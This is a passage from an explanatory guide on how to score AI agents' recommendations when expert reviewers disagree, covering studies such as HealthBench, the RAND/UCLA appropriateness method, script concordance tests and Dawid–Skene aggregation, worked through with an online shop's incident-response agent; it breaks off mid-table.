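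In the interviews, it is useful to ask reviewers what would have to change for them to give the opposite rating. If the answer is a fact, such as how long the outage would last, the shop may be able to look it up. If the reviewer took "acceptable" to mean something other than what was intended, the shop can rewrite the form. If the reviewer accepts the facts and understands the form but still gives the same rating, the disagreement probably comes from the reviewer's priorities. The shop can check this by testing whether the priority the reviewer states predicts their ratings of new items.

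### What divided physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing language models. Physicians helped check its automated scoring by deciding whether a model's response met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a response and one of 34 rubric criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

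| Source of variation | Share of label variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Rubric criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 81.8% |

Little of the disagreement came from level noise, the tendency of some physicians to rate more harshly or leniently than others. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual ratings lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion the physicians applied affected whether a response passed, but it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed.

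Borgohain and Mariathas overestimate pattern and occasion noise by attributing the whole residual to it. Their model has no term for the individual case, so if two physicians both pass one response and both fail another, the residual includes that difference too. The published figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and with yes-or-no ratings, the variance within cases is half the rate of disagreement, or 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement about the same case accounts for about 60% of it, including the 2.4% from differences in general strictness.

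The 2.4% may also understate how much individual physicians differ. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treated each criterion, the criterion's own share fell by half. This suggests some physicians were strict about certain criteria and lenient about others, which would not show in an overall average.

For 8,526 cases, other physicians had already agreed on what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

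| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement (the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement), while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This is possibly because the physicians were judging the response, not choosing a treatment. Two doctors who are unsure which drug is best can still agree that a response stated the uncertainty.

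This suggests that supplying missing facts may reduce disagreement, but it doesn't prove it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared different conversations. They didn't add the missing facts to a conversation and ask the same physicians again. The categories also explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

We also can't tell from the data how much of the disagreement was occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. It could be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

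### What divided three psychiatrists

The Stanford study *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* used only three psychiatrists, but each rated all 360 responses. Four language models had written the responses to invented messages about mental health, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales, they worked independently and gave each response eight scores from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation for a single rating ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI's role) to 0.295 for active listening.

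Suicide and self-harm were among the most divisive topics. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by 0.598 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference was slightly larger for hallucinations, at 0.602, although the researchers single out suicide and self-harm as the worst cases.

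Much of the disagreement was too regular to be occasion noise. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high scores only when a response included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

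The interviews revealed three clinical outlooks. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and pointed out that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. C emphasised cultural context, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another. The researchers consider all three outlooks legitimate and doubt that more practice or discussion would remove the disagreement.

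For boundaries, however, the scale may have caused some of the disagreement. Its description of a 2 was "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A response with no disclaimer that didn't overstep had no obvious place on the scale, so C could score it by the first half of the description and A by the second. With two separate questions, the psychiatrists might have agreed on whether a response disclosed that it came from an AI, and disagreed only on whether it needed to.

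The researchers' description of C as a consistently severe critic is also doubtful. C gave the lowest average scores for empathy and boundaries but the highest on both harm scales, 4.73 and 4.78. The researchers took those high scores to mean that C saw more harm, but on their rubric a 5 means no harm. If C followed the rubric, C found the responses safer than the other reviewers did but less adequate as support. C's severity would then depend on the criterion, which C's overall average would not show.

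### Why the two studies differ

The main figures from the two studies measure different things, and a low figure is good in HealthBench but bad in the psychiatrists' study. HealthBench's 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from physicians' general strictness, while the psychiatrists' correlations measure the share that comes from differences between responses. A rough equivalent for HealthBench is the 40% of variance that isn't disagreement about the same case, or a correlation of about 0.4. The physicians still agreed more than the psychiatrists, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the main figures.

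The remaining gap is probably due in part to the task, since deciding whether a response meets one stated criterion is a narrower judgment than rating how empathetic it is. Yes-or-no answers can also hide differences in strictness, because two reviewers who would rate a response 3 and 5 on a scale may both pass it.

The number of reviewers matters too. One unusual physician among 186 has little effect on the overall figures, but one unusual psychiatrist among three can change them a lot. On boundaries, psychiatrists A and B averaged 3.82 and 3.54, while C averaged 2.13. But 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two physicians, so any disagreement was one against one. The physicians were also anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't ask them for their reasons.

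A study of three psychiatrists can show that trained people with the same instructions can disagree consistently and explain why, but it is too small to show how common each outlook is or whether another psychiatrist would have a different one. Because only one person held each outlook, it is also hard to separate the outlook from that person's other habits. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after giving them, and nobody tested whether they would give the same ratings again.

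The researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the responses were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. That makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, but a poll doesn't show whether the psychiatrists polled disagreed for the same reasons.

### Adjudication and what it can remove

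Many teams settle disagreements by adjudication, in which reviewers discuss an item or a third person decides. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it while building *PHMForge*, a test for agents that diagnose industrial machines and recommend maintenance. Two experts independently rated 30 of the test's scenarios from 1 to 4 for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer. On seven scenarios, their ratings differed by at least two points on at least one criterion. Each expert then reread those scenarios knowing the other's scores, and the two discussed any remaining disagreements with a third expert. The team revised six of the scenarios and replaced the seventh.

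This was sensible quality control because the experts were rating test questions, not an agent's recommendations, and a vague question or wrong reference answer should be fixed. But seeing a colleague's score can lead an expert to give a similar one, so a blind second rating would have been a better first step. The process also takes a lot of work. If all 99 scenarios had produced disagreements at the same rate, about 23 would have needed another review.

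Li and colleagues applied a stricter rule to the 20 of their 99 scenarios that asked about costs and safety regulations. A second expert worked out each answer independently, and the team kept only the answers on which both experts agreed. This makes an agent's score easier to defend, but it also tends to exclude decisions on which competent engineers differ, such as whether to stop a machine for repairs now or risk running it until the next planned shutdown. An agent could score very well without anyone learning how it handles those decisions.

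The psychiatrists' study raises a broader objection: experts who discuss their ratings for long enough may start to conform instead of judging independently. This is a good reason not to adjudicate whether an AI should always identify itself. The objection is weaker when the question is whether a particular response did so, because anyone can check by reading it. Evaluators can adjudicate facts and misreadings while leaving differences in priorities alone. They should keep the original ratings and a list of any items they remove.

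### Items 7 to 10

Suppose the shop's reviewers rate all ten recommendations again after six weeks, mixed in with new ones. B now accepts item 10, and the other 39 ratings stay the same. Reviewers changed 2.5% of their own ratings, whereas pairs of reviewers disagreed 25% of the time in the first round, so occasion noise accounts for roughly a tenth of the disagreement. One changed rating is too little evidence for a precise figure, but the shop now knows which rating to ask about. When asked about item 10, B rereads it and finds the mistake. If B had misread the item the same way both times, the second rating would not have revealed the mistake, but the interview still could have.

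A and B still disagree with C and D on items 7 to 9, although all four are about equally strict overall. The shop now adds the missing facts. For item 7, it tells the reviewers that the rollback would lose 40 orders and restore the checkout ten minutes sooner. Nobody changes their rating. In the interviews, A says he or she would accept losing up to 500 orders to save those ten minutes, while C would accept losing no more than five. A and C would therefore both approve a rollback that lost three orders and both reject one that lost 1,000. They disagree only when the loss falls between their limits, as it does for item 7.

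The same priorities explain items 8 and 9. The shop can test this explanation on a new recommendation, such as restarting the login service at once, which would empty customers' baskets. The shop should predict that A and B will accept and that C and D will reject. If all four reviewers decided by coin toss, they would match that prediction one time in 16, so the shop needs several such items before it can trust the explanation.

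## Scoring a recommendation against a divided panel

The shop now knows why its reviewers disagree, but it still has to choose a rule for combining the four ratings into one score for the agent. That rule determines how much weight an objection gets.

### Five rules for the same ratings

| Rule | Items that earn credit | Score | Score after B corrects item 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four reviewers must accept | 1 to 4 | 40% | 50% |
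| More than half must accept | 1 to 4, 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean acceptance | Each item earns the share who accept it | 62.5% | 65% |
| One acceptance is enough | 1 to 4, 7 to 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Less satisfied camp | 1 to 4, half of 10 | 45% | 50% |

All five calculations are correct, but an agent scoring 40% looks like a failure and one scoring 80% looks nearly ready for use.

If all four reviewers must accept a recommendation, any one of them can veto it, so B's misreading alone lowered the agent's score by ten points. Adding reviewers can lower this score but never raise it. The opposite is true if one acceptance is enough, and a single reviewer who approves everything would bring the score to 100%.

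The score under the majority rule depends on how the shop counts the ties on items 7 to 9. If it counted a tie as a pass, the score would rise from 50% to 80%.

Mean acceptance is the expected share of recommendations that would go ahead if one of the four reviewers, chosen at random, had to approve each one. Here it is 62.5%. An agent that could only recommend the action or advise against it would score at most 82.5% on these ten situations. On item 7, for example, either choice earns 0.5.

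The last rule averages the ratings within each department and keeps the lower average, so ten more engineers who think like A couldn't outvote customer operations. However, someone has to decide how to group the reviewers into camps. If every reviewer is a separate camp, the rule becomes unanimity and gives 40%. If the whole panel is one camp, it becomes mean acceptance and gives 62.5%.

### Matching the rule to the action

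Suppose reviewers disagree about whether an action will work, and the shop treats the share who accept it as a rough probability, p, that it will. If success gains G and failure costs H, the action is worth taking when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H, or:

p > H / (G + H)

An engineer can undo a change in traffic routing within minutes. If a mistaken change does a quarter as much harm as a successful one does good, the threshold is 20%, so only one of the four reviewers has to accept. If deleting data by mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct deletion does good, the threshold is 90%, so all four have to accept.

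Unanimity therefore suits irreversible actions, especially those the agent can carry out without approval. One acceptance is enough when the agent only lists options for an engineer, who can easily ignore a bad one. A majority works well for routine decisions under an agreed policy, where most disagreements are slips like B's. Mean acceptance is useful for tracking an agent over months. The less satisfied camp is a better guide when an action helps one group and harms another.

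The formula can't settle items 7 to 9, where the reviewers disagree about the size of H rather than about whether the action will work.

The shop can also use different rules for different actions. If it requires unanimous acceptance for the three recommendations that destroy something (items 6, 7 and 8) and at least one acceptance for the rest, the agent scores 60%. Waiting (item 9) counts as reversible here because the team can stop waiting at any time, though customers who gave up on the slow checkout may not come back.

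In medicine, inaction can also cause harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. For comparison, it included an imaginary adviser that always reassured the patient and recommended no test or treatment. This adviser made at least one potentially severe error in about 29% of cases, compared with about 9% for the best model and 22% for the worst. Across the models, 76.6% of severe errors were omissions.

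How safe doing nothing looks depends on whether the evaluator counts severe errors or patients at risk. The do-nothing adviser put a larger share of patients at risk than any of the models did. But it made only 29 severe errors in total, while the two worst models made about 40 each because they made several in the same case.

An evaluator who scores only the recommendations an agent makes, and requires the whole panel to accept them, will reward the agent for withholding recommendations. The evaluator should also score the incidents in which the agent recommended nothing.

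### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a formal way to score medical procedures in the 1980s. Clinical trials often didn't cover the patients whom doctors saw, so the researchers combined the available evidence with experts' ratings. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

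1. Researchers review the evidence and list specific situations, such as a heart patient with particular symptoms and test results.
2. Each panellist works alone and rates the procedure in each situation from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).
3. The panel meets for a day or two. Panellists see how the ratings spread, discuss the differences, clarify any badly described situations and rate everything again individually. The moderator doesn't push them to agree.
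4. Researchers take the median, the middle rating when they line up all the ratings in order. A median of 7 to 9 means "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If the ratings fail a test for disagreement, the result is "uncertain" whatever the median.

In the usual test for a panel of nine, there is disagreement if at least three people rate the procedure from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. Suppose the shop recruits five more reviewers and gets these ratings:

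| Recommendation | Nine ratings, in order | Median | Disagreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a faulty feature (item 4) | 7 7 8 8 8 9 9 9 9 | 8 | No | Appropriate |
| Roll back the checkout software (item 7) | 1 2 2 3 5 7 8 8 9 | 5 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Roll back the payment software (item 8) | 1 2 2 6 7 7 8 8 8 | 7 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Clear a cache that may not be the cause | 4 5 5 5 5 5 6 6 6 | 5 | No | Uncertain |

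Without the test, the method would classify the payment rollback as appropriate because its median is 7, even though a third of the panel thinks it would do much more harm than good.

Counting people at each end works less well for panels of other sizes, so Fitch and colleagues also give a formula. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and finds disagreement if that distance is greater than:

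2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint between the two percentiles)

For the payment rollback, the percentiles are 3.6 and 7.6, so the distance is 4.0 and the midpoint is 5.6. The limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 3.25. The distance exceeds it, so this also counts as disagreement. The limit rises as the ratings move towards one end of the scale, because a few dissenters can then widen the spread even though most of the panel agrees.

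The word "uncertain" covers different situations. Fitch and colleagues point out that a middling median can come from experts who all give middling ratings, from two opposed camps, or from ratings scattered across the whole scale. Even a single 5 can mean that benefits and harms are about equal or that the rater can't judge. Penn Medicine's *appropriateness rating* partly solves this with a separate category, "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)", for procedures on which most of the committee's ratings deviate from its median. The shop could add a similar category, since a cache that nobody feels strongly about needs more evidence and the checkout rollback needs a decision about priorities.

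The method also involves value judgements. With an even number of panellists, the median can be 6.5. Most users round this up to "appropriate", which Fitch and colleagues say favours doctors' autonomy. Panellists must ignore cost, so the shop would have to tell its reviewers whether lost orders count as a harm or as a cost. The result for item 7 could depend on that instruction.

Wu and colleagues adapted the nine-point scale to score language models. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions for the harm of taking it and the harm of leaving it out. Models were not penalized for choosing one of two equally good antibiotics. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, so if two called it severe and the third called it moderate, it counted as moderate. One lenient doctor could therefore keep an error from counting as severe, whereas under the shop's unanimity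 rule one objection is enough to fail the agent.

### Script concordance tests

Medical educators use script concordance tests to assess reasoning where experienced doctors disagree. A question might describe an elderly patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung. The doctor is considering a scan that uses contrast dye, then learns that the patient has had mild kidney trouble, which the dye could make worse. The test-taker rates how this changes the case for the scan, from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour).

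A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions separately. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual scoring rule:

credit = number of experts who chose that answer / number who chose the most popular answer

A recommendation's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular option. If six of ten experts choose one option, three choose another and one chooses a third, the options score 6/6 = 1, 3/6 = 0.5 and 1/6 ≈ 0.17. An option that nobody chose scores 0. Every question is therefore worth up to one point, however divided the panel is.

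If the shop treats each of its agent's recommendations as a vote to act, the agent earns full credit on items 1 to 4 and item 10, and also on items 7 to 9 because accepting and rejecting are equally popular there. The total is 80%, the same as when one acceptance is enough. If a fifth reviewer sided with the engineers on item 9, the agent's credit there would fall from 1 to 0.67. Four reviewers are too few for such a sensitive rule, and Fournier and colleagues recommend between 10 and 20.

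There is some evidence that the scores reflect reasoning ability. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, cites research in which scores rose with candidates' level of training and predicted their reasoning in later oral exams. Fournier and colleagues also report that questions on which experts vary detect differences in experience better than questions on which they agree, although very large disagreements only add noise.

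The rule still rewards popular answers, which can be wrong. If one of ten experts misreads a question, as B misread item 10, anyone who makes the same mistake earns 0.17. If only one expert notices something important, the right answer earns no more than 0.17 either. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, therefore describes its scores as agreement with combined expert opinion, not with an external standard.

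The review of specialist exams warns that experts can misunderstand the five-point scale, and cites a recommendation to use three points instead. Partial credit may also reward caution, because if a panel rarely chooses −2 or +2, someone who tones down every answer could gain points without reasoning any better. Fournier and colleagues advise spreading the best answers across the scale, which should limit this.

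Experts don't always agree on what makes a good question. In *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach*, seven reviewers rated 52 draft questions on plastic surgery. The correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from −0.22 to +0.38, so some pairs tended to disagree about which questions were better. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) write in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* that rival scoring methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

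Developers also can't tell from a credit of 0.5 what was wrong with the agent's answer. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, asked medical students to write down the reasoning behind each answer and compared it with the experts' reasoning. The shop could do the same with its agent's explanations to find recommendations that earned credit despite bad reasoning.

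### How language models have scored

Language models did worse on script concordance tests than on ordinary medical exams. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, which gave ten models 750 questions from ten collections. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The better models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully qualified doctors.

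The models, especially those trained to reason at length, chose the extreme answers too often, which McCoy and colleagues call overconfidence. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview also scored below GPT-4o, although it usually did better on other medical tests. Some of the gap could come from the scoring rule, since a model that picks the right direction but too extreme an answer may score almost nothing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

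In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote similar questions from real emergency-room records. Two doctors answered each question and gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. A large panel of specialists would have been too much work to arrange, so a third doctor settled the differences, which again produced a single gold label. A model whose answer matches the overruled doctor's loses marks, though fewer for a near miss than for an answer in the opposite direction. The original test would have given both doctors' answers some credit.

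### Consensus and divergence zones

Another approach is to require a match only where reviewers agree. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao et al., 2026) used it to test a judge that rates how human a chatbot sounds. Three experts scored 712 chatbot responses as 0 (fatally flawed), 1 (poor) or 2 (good). On the 364 responses (51%) where the experts agreed unanimously, called the consensus zone, the judge had to match their score. On the other 348, called the divergence zone, it only had to give a score that a reasonable person might give.

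For the shop's agent, items 1 to 6 form the consensus zone, and the agent is right on four of the six. Once B corrects the misreading, item 10 joins them and the agent is right on five of seven, or 71%. The shop would report that figure separately from its findings on items 7 to 9. Separate reporting is more informative than a single score of 50% or 65%, because the two failures in the consensus zone are clearly the agent's fault.

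The boundary between the zones depends on the size of the panel. If each reviewer independently misreads one clear item in ten, a panel of three will be unanimous on about 73% of clear items, but a panel of ten will be unanimous on only about 35%. A large panel should therefore require less than unanimity, or correct obvious mistakes before drawing the boundary.

It is also hard to say what counts as reasonable in the divergence zone. Lin and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy in the consensus zone, but they only discussed two examples from the divergence zone, so the judge's accuracy wasn't measured on nearly half of the responses.

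A study of breast cancer treatment shows what such a gap can hide. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, gave four language models 81 questions on which between 61 and 69 specialists had voted at a conference. They measured the strength of the specialists' consensus as:

100 × (share choosing the top answer − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

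Here k is the number of options. With two options, a 50–50 split like item 7 scores 0, a 75–25 split like item 10 scores 50, and unanimity scores 100. The models chose the specialists' top answer less than half the time when consensus was weak, and 75% to 100% of the time when it was nearly unanimous.

On 40 questions, no more than two of the four models chose the specialists' top answer. An oncologist on the research team reviewed the models' reasons. In 14 cases the models had made a defensible choice, and in 8 they had raised a good point that the specialists had underweighted. In the other 18, they had missed or misread evidence. For example, they assumed that a drug that worked when started before surgery would also work when started afterward, although trials of the later treatment had failed. One person's review is limited evidence, but it suggests that an evaluator who excuses every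 departure from a divided panel will also excuse many plain errors.

Accepting more than one answer has the same weakness. Overall, the models matched the specialists' top answer 54% to 64% of the time. When Oseledchyk and colleagues accepted either of the two most popular answers, on questions with at least three options, the match rate rose to between 77% and 89%. But a random guess among three options matches one of the top two answers 67% of the time, so part of the increase comes from the looser rule.

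On items 7 to 9, the shop could check the parts of a recommendation that both camps can agree about, such as whether the agent got the facts right, said that the rollback would lose 40 orders and save ten minutes, and mentioned the alternative. An agent that recommends a rollback and states these effects deserves a better mark than one that calls the rollback harmless, even if C and D would reject both recommendations.

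### When the average suits nobody

Suppose the agent must recommend how long to wait before rolling back the checkout software. Reviewers A and B want to roll back immediately, while C and D want to wait 60 minutes so that customers can finish their orders. If the shop scores the agent by the average squared distance from the reviewers' answers, a wait of 30 minutes gets an error of 900 and either camp's answer gets 1,800. An agent tuned to this score will recommend 30 minutes. Waiting that long prolongs the outage and may still lose orders, so all four reviewers might reject the recommendation.

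Averaging does the same to ratings. A 2 and a 4 from two of the Stanford psychiatrists become a 3. Scoring by absolute distance, which favors the median, doesn't help with the rollback, because every wait from 0 to 60 minutes is an average of 30 minutes away from the four answers.

Someone who runs a service still has to choose a time. Fitch and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where doctors "must nonetheless make decisions every day" without good evidence. This is a strong argument for having a way to decide, but it doesn't show that the average is a good decision. The shop could let a director choose, or follow customer operations when orders are at risk and the engineers otherwise. Either would produce an answer that at least some reviewers support.

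Script concordance scoring gives no credit for a middle answer, such as 30 minutes, if no expert chose it. But if no reviewer had thought of saving the open orders and then rolling back at once, an agent that suggested this would also get no credit. Lin and colleagues object to matching human ratings too closely because a judgement can be reasonable even if nobody on the panel gave it. The simplest solution is to show the new option to the panel as a separate item.

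### Keeping hard limits outside the vote

Some recommendations should fail no matter how many reviewers like them. GrowLoop first checks each response for a fatal flaw, such as a safety breach, and gives it a 0 if it finds one. Otherwise, it scores the response on quality. Lin and colleagues chose this over a weighted total because good style shouldn't make up for a breach.

This check would change nothing on the shop's ten items, because item 6, which deletes the unread error logs, already scores 0 under all five rules. But when the shop combines the items, nine excellent recommendations and one deletion would still average 90%. The shop should therefore report the number of breaches beside the score and set a separate limit on them, which could be zero. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) similarly proposes a separate flag for safety-critical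 errors next to its five-point scales, though the flag has not yet been tested for consistent use by reviewers.

A panel vote is a poor way to set the limits. The three GrowLoop experts gave one response scores of 0, 1 and 2, so one expert considered it fatally flawed and another good. Another response offered a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. The judge flagged it, but all three experts gave it a passing or good score, so a vote would have accepted it.

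The shop's director should write the limits in advance, in terms that someone can check. "Never delete logs that nobody has saved elsewhere" works better than "never act recklessly". One reviewer's report of a breach should then be enough to trigger a check, even if every other reviewer accepted the recommendation.

Limits can also require the agent to act. Fitch and colleagues distinguish an appropriate procedure, whose benefits outweigh its risks, from a necessary one, which it would be wrong not to offer. Panels using their method can rate necessity in a third round. The shop might require its agent to alert a person whenever customers are being charged twice, in which case staying silent would also be a breach.

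The shop can treat the director's rule against discarding unsaved orders as a hard limit, so any later recommendation to discard them fails without a panel vote. The shop shouldn't count the rollback in item 7 as a breach, because the rule came afterward.

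## Comparing agents with a divided panel

Suppose another company offers the shop a rival agent, and the shop replays the ten incidents to compare the two. The rival gives the same advice as the current agent on items 1 to 6 and item 10, and the opposite advice on the other three. It recommends letting customers finish their orders before both rollbacks (items 7 and 8) and restarting the slow checkout at once (item 9). With B's misreading of item 10 corrected, the reviewers accept these shares of each agent's recommendations:

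| | Engineers (A and B) | Customer operations (C and D) | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Rival agent | 60% | 70% | 65% |

The panel as a whole rates the agents equally, and a majority vote doesn't separate them. An evaluator who needs a winner might look for a statistical method to identify the more reliable reviewers and give their ratings more weight.

### The Dawid–Skene model

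The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the right answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses the original data, in which anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

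The model assumes that every item has a hidden correct level, such as "good" or "bad" for a recommendation. Each reviewer has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that the reviewer gives each rating to an item at each level. A strict reviewer, for example, might accept 70% of good recommendations and 2% of bad ones.

If the shop knew the correct levels, it could count each reviewer's errors. If it knew the error rates, it could work out the probable levels. It knows neither, so the method alternates between them:

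1. Start with a guess at the probability that each item is good, such as the share of reviewers who accepted it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate each reviewer's confusion matrix.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Step 3 uses this formula:

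γ(i, c) = μ(c) × product over reviewers of π_r(c, y_ir) / sum of the same expression over all levels

Here γ(i, c) is the probability that item i is at level c, μ(c) is the share of all items at that level, y_ir is reviewer r's rating of item i, and π_r(c, y) is the chance that reviewer r gives rating y to an item at level c. Step 2 uses two more:

μ(c) = average of γ(i, c) over all items

π_r(c, y) = sum of γ(i, c) over items that r rated y / sum of γ(i, c) over all items that r rated

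The method works best on the shop's original ratings, which include B's misreading. After the first pass through step 2, the model estimates that 62.5% of recommendations are good and that A accepts 92% of good recommendations and 33% of bad ones, B accepts 80% and 27%, and C and D each accept 84% and 20%. A, C and D accepted item 10 and B rejected it. The figure for "good" is 0.625 × 0.92 × 0.20 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.081, and the figure for "bad" is 0.375 × 0.33 × 0.73 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004. The probability that item 10 is good is therefore 0.081 / 0.085, or about 96%, although only three of the four reviewers accepted it.

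Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure" in their abstract. It improves the fit at every step, but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its final answer is hard to guarantee, because it can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Pullin and colleagues note that it also often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. They add weak prior information, worth about eight imaginary ratings, to pull the estimates away from those extremes.

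### Keeping the uncertainty in the score

Evaluators often use the model to choose the most probable level for each item and then discard the probabilities. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep them. Their statistical model is essentially Dawid and Skene's with some smoothing, but each item earns partial credit:

credit(i) = sum over levels of γ(i, c) × v(c)

The evaluator chooses the values v(c), for example 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. If a recommendation has a 20% chance of being incorrect, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 50% chance of being correct, its credit is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Using only the most probable level would give it a credit of 1. An agent's score is the average credit of its items.

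Bonagiri and colleagues care less about recovering each item's correct level than about whether the ranking of agents would survive a change of reviewers. They define stability as:

stability = average of τ_b(ranking from all reviewers, ranking from a random subset of them)

Kendall's τ_b measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

Their first proposition is that, under majority vote, the average stability is below 1 if at least one item's majority depends on a single vote, because some subsets of reviewers will leave out the deciding vote. The proof also requires the agents' scores to be close enough for a flipped item to change the ranking, but the proposition doesn't include this condition.

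The second proposition covers STABLEVAL when the panel is fixed and the number of items grows without limit. If the model of the reviewers is correct and the data are sufficient to determine its parameters, the scores from the full panel and from a subset of it converge. With enough items, both sets of scores then put agents whose true scores differ in the same order.

The two propositions make majority vote look worse than it is, because the first covers a limited number of items and the second an unlimited number. With accept-or-reject ratings, the assumptions behind the second proposition would make majority vote more stable too. Errors make good and bad agents harder to tell apart, but the better agent still scores higher on average as long as majorities accept good recommendations more often than bad ones.

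Bonagiri and colleagues tested the methods on four existing datasets. The last three columns show how much the agents' ranks moved when the researchers used different subsets of annotators, so lower figures are better.

| Dataset | What people rated | Annotators | Unanimous items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers from six language models | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
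| ConvAbuse | Abuse in conversations with two chatbots | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | Accuracy of summaries from two systems | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | Medical summaries from six systems | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL gave the steadiest ranking on one dataset, tied on two and did worst on the fourth. The ties are weak evidence because those datasets have only two systems each, with scores far apart. In QAGS, about a third of the items split two to one, but the majority-vote ranking never changed in the subsets the researchers drew. MSLR has only 39 summaries and two annotators. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that reliability estimates may be unstable on very small panels, and the shop's panel of four is not much larger.

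The gain on MT-Bench is also hard to interpret. Its annotators compared two answers and picked a winner or a tie, and Bonagiri and colleagues converted wins, ties and losses into "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect". An answer can beat a weak model's answer and lose to a strong model's, and the conversion records this as disagreement about whether the answer is correct. The ranking of the six models barely changed when the researchers tried other conversions, but that doesn't show how much of the recorded disagreement was real.

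In simulations with known correct levels, STABLEVAL's squared error was about a third lower than majority vote's when 40% of the annotators were adversarial, but about a fifth higher when each item had only three labels. Dawid–Skene with a single chosen level had the lowest error in every setting, and it tied with STABLEVAL in the simulations that measured stability.

### When there is no hidden correct answer

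These simulations gave every item a correct level, which is exactly what items 7 to 9 lack. The shop can see what happens by running the Dawid–Skene algorithm on its original ratings:

| Estimated probability of being good | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rollback (items 7 and 8) | 50% | 36% | 15% | 2% |
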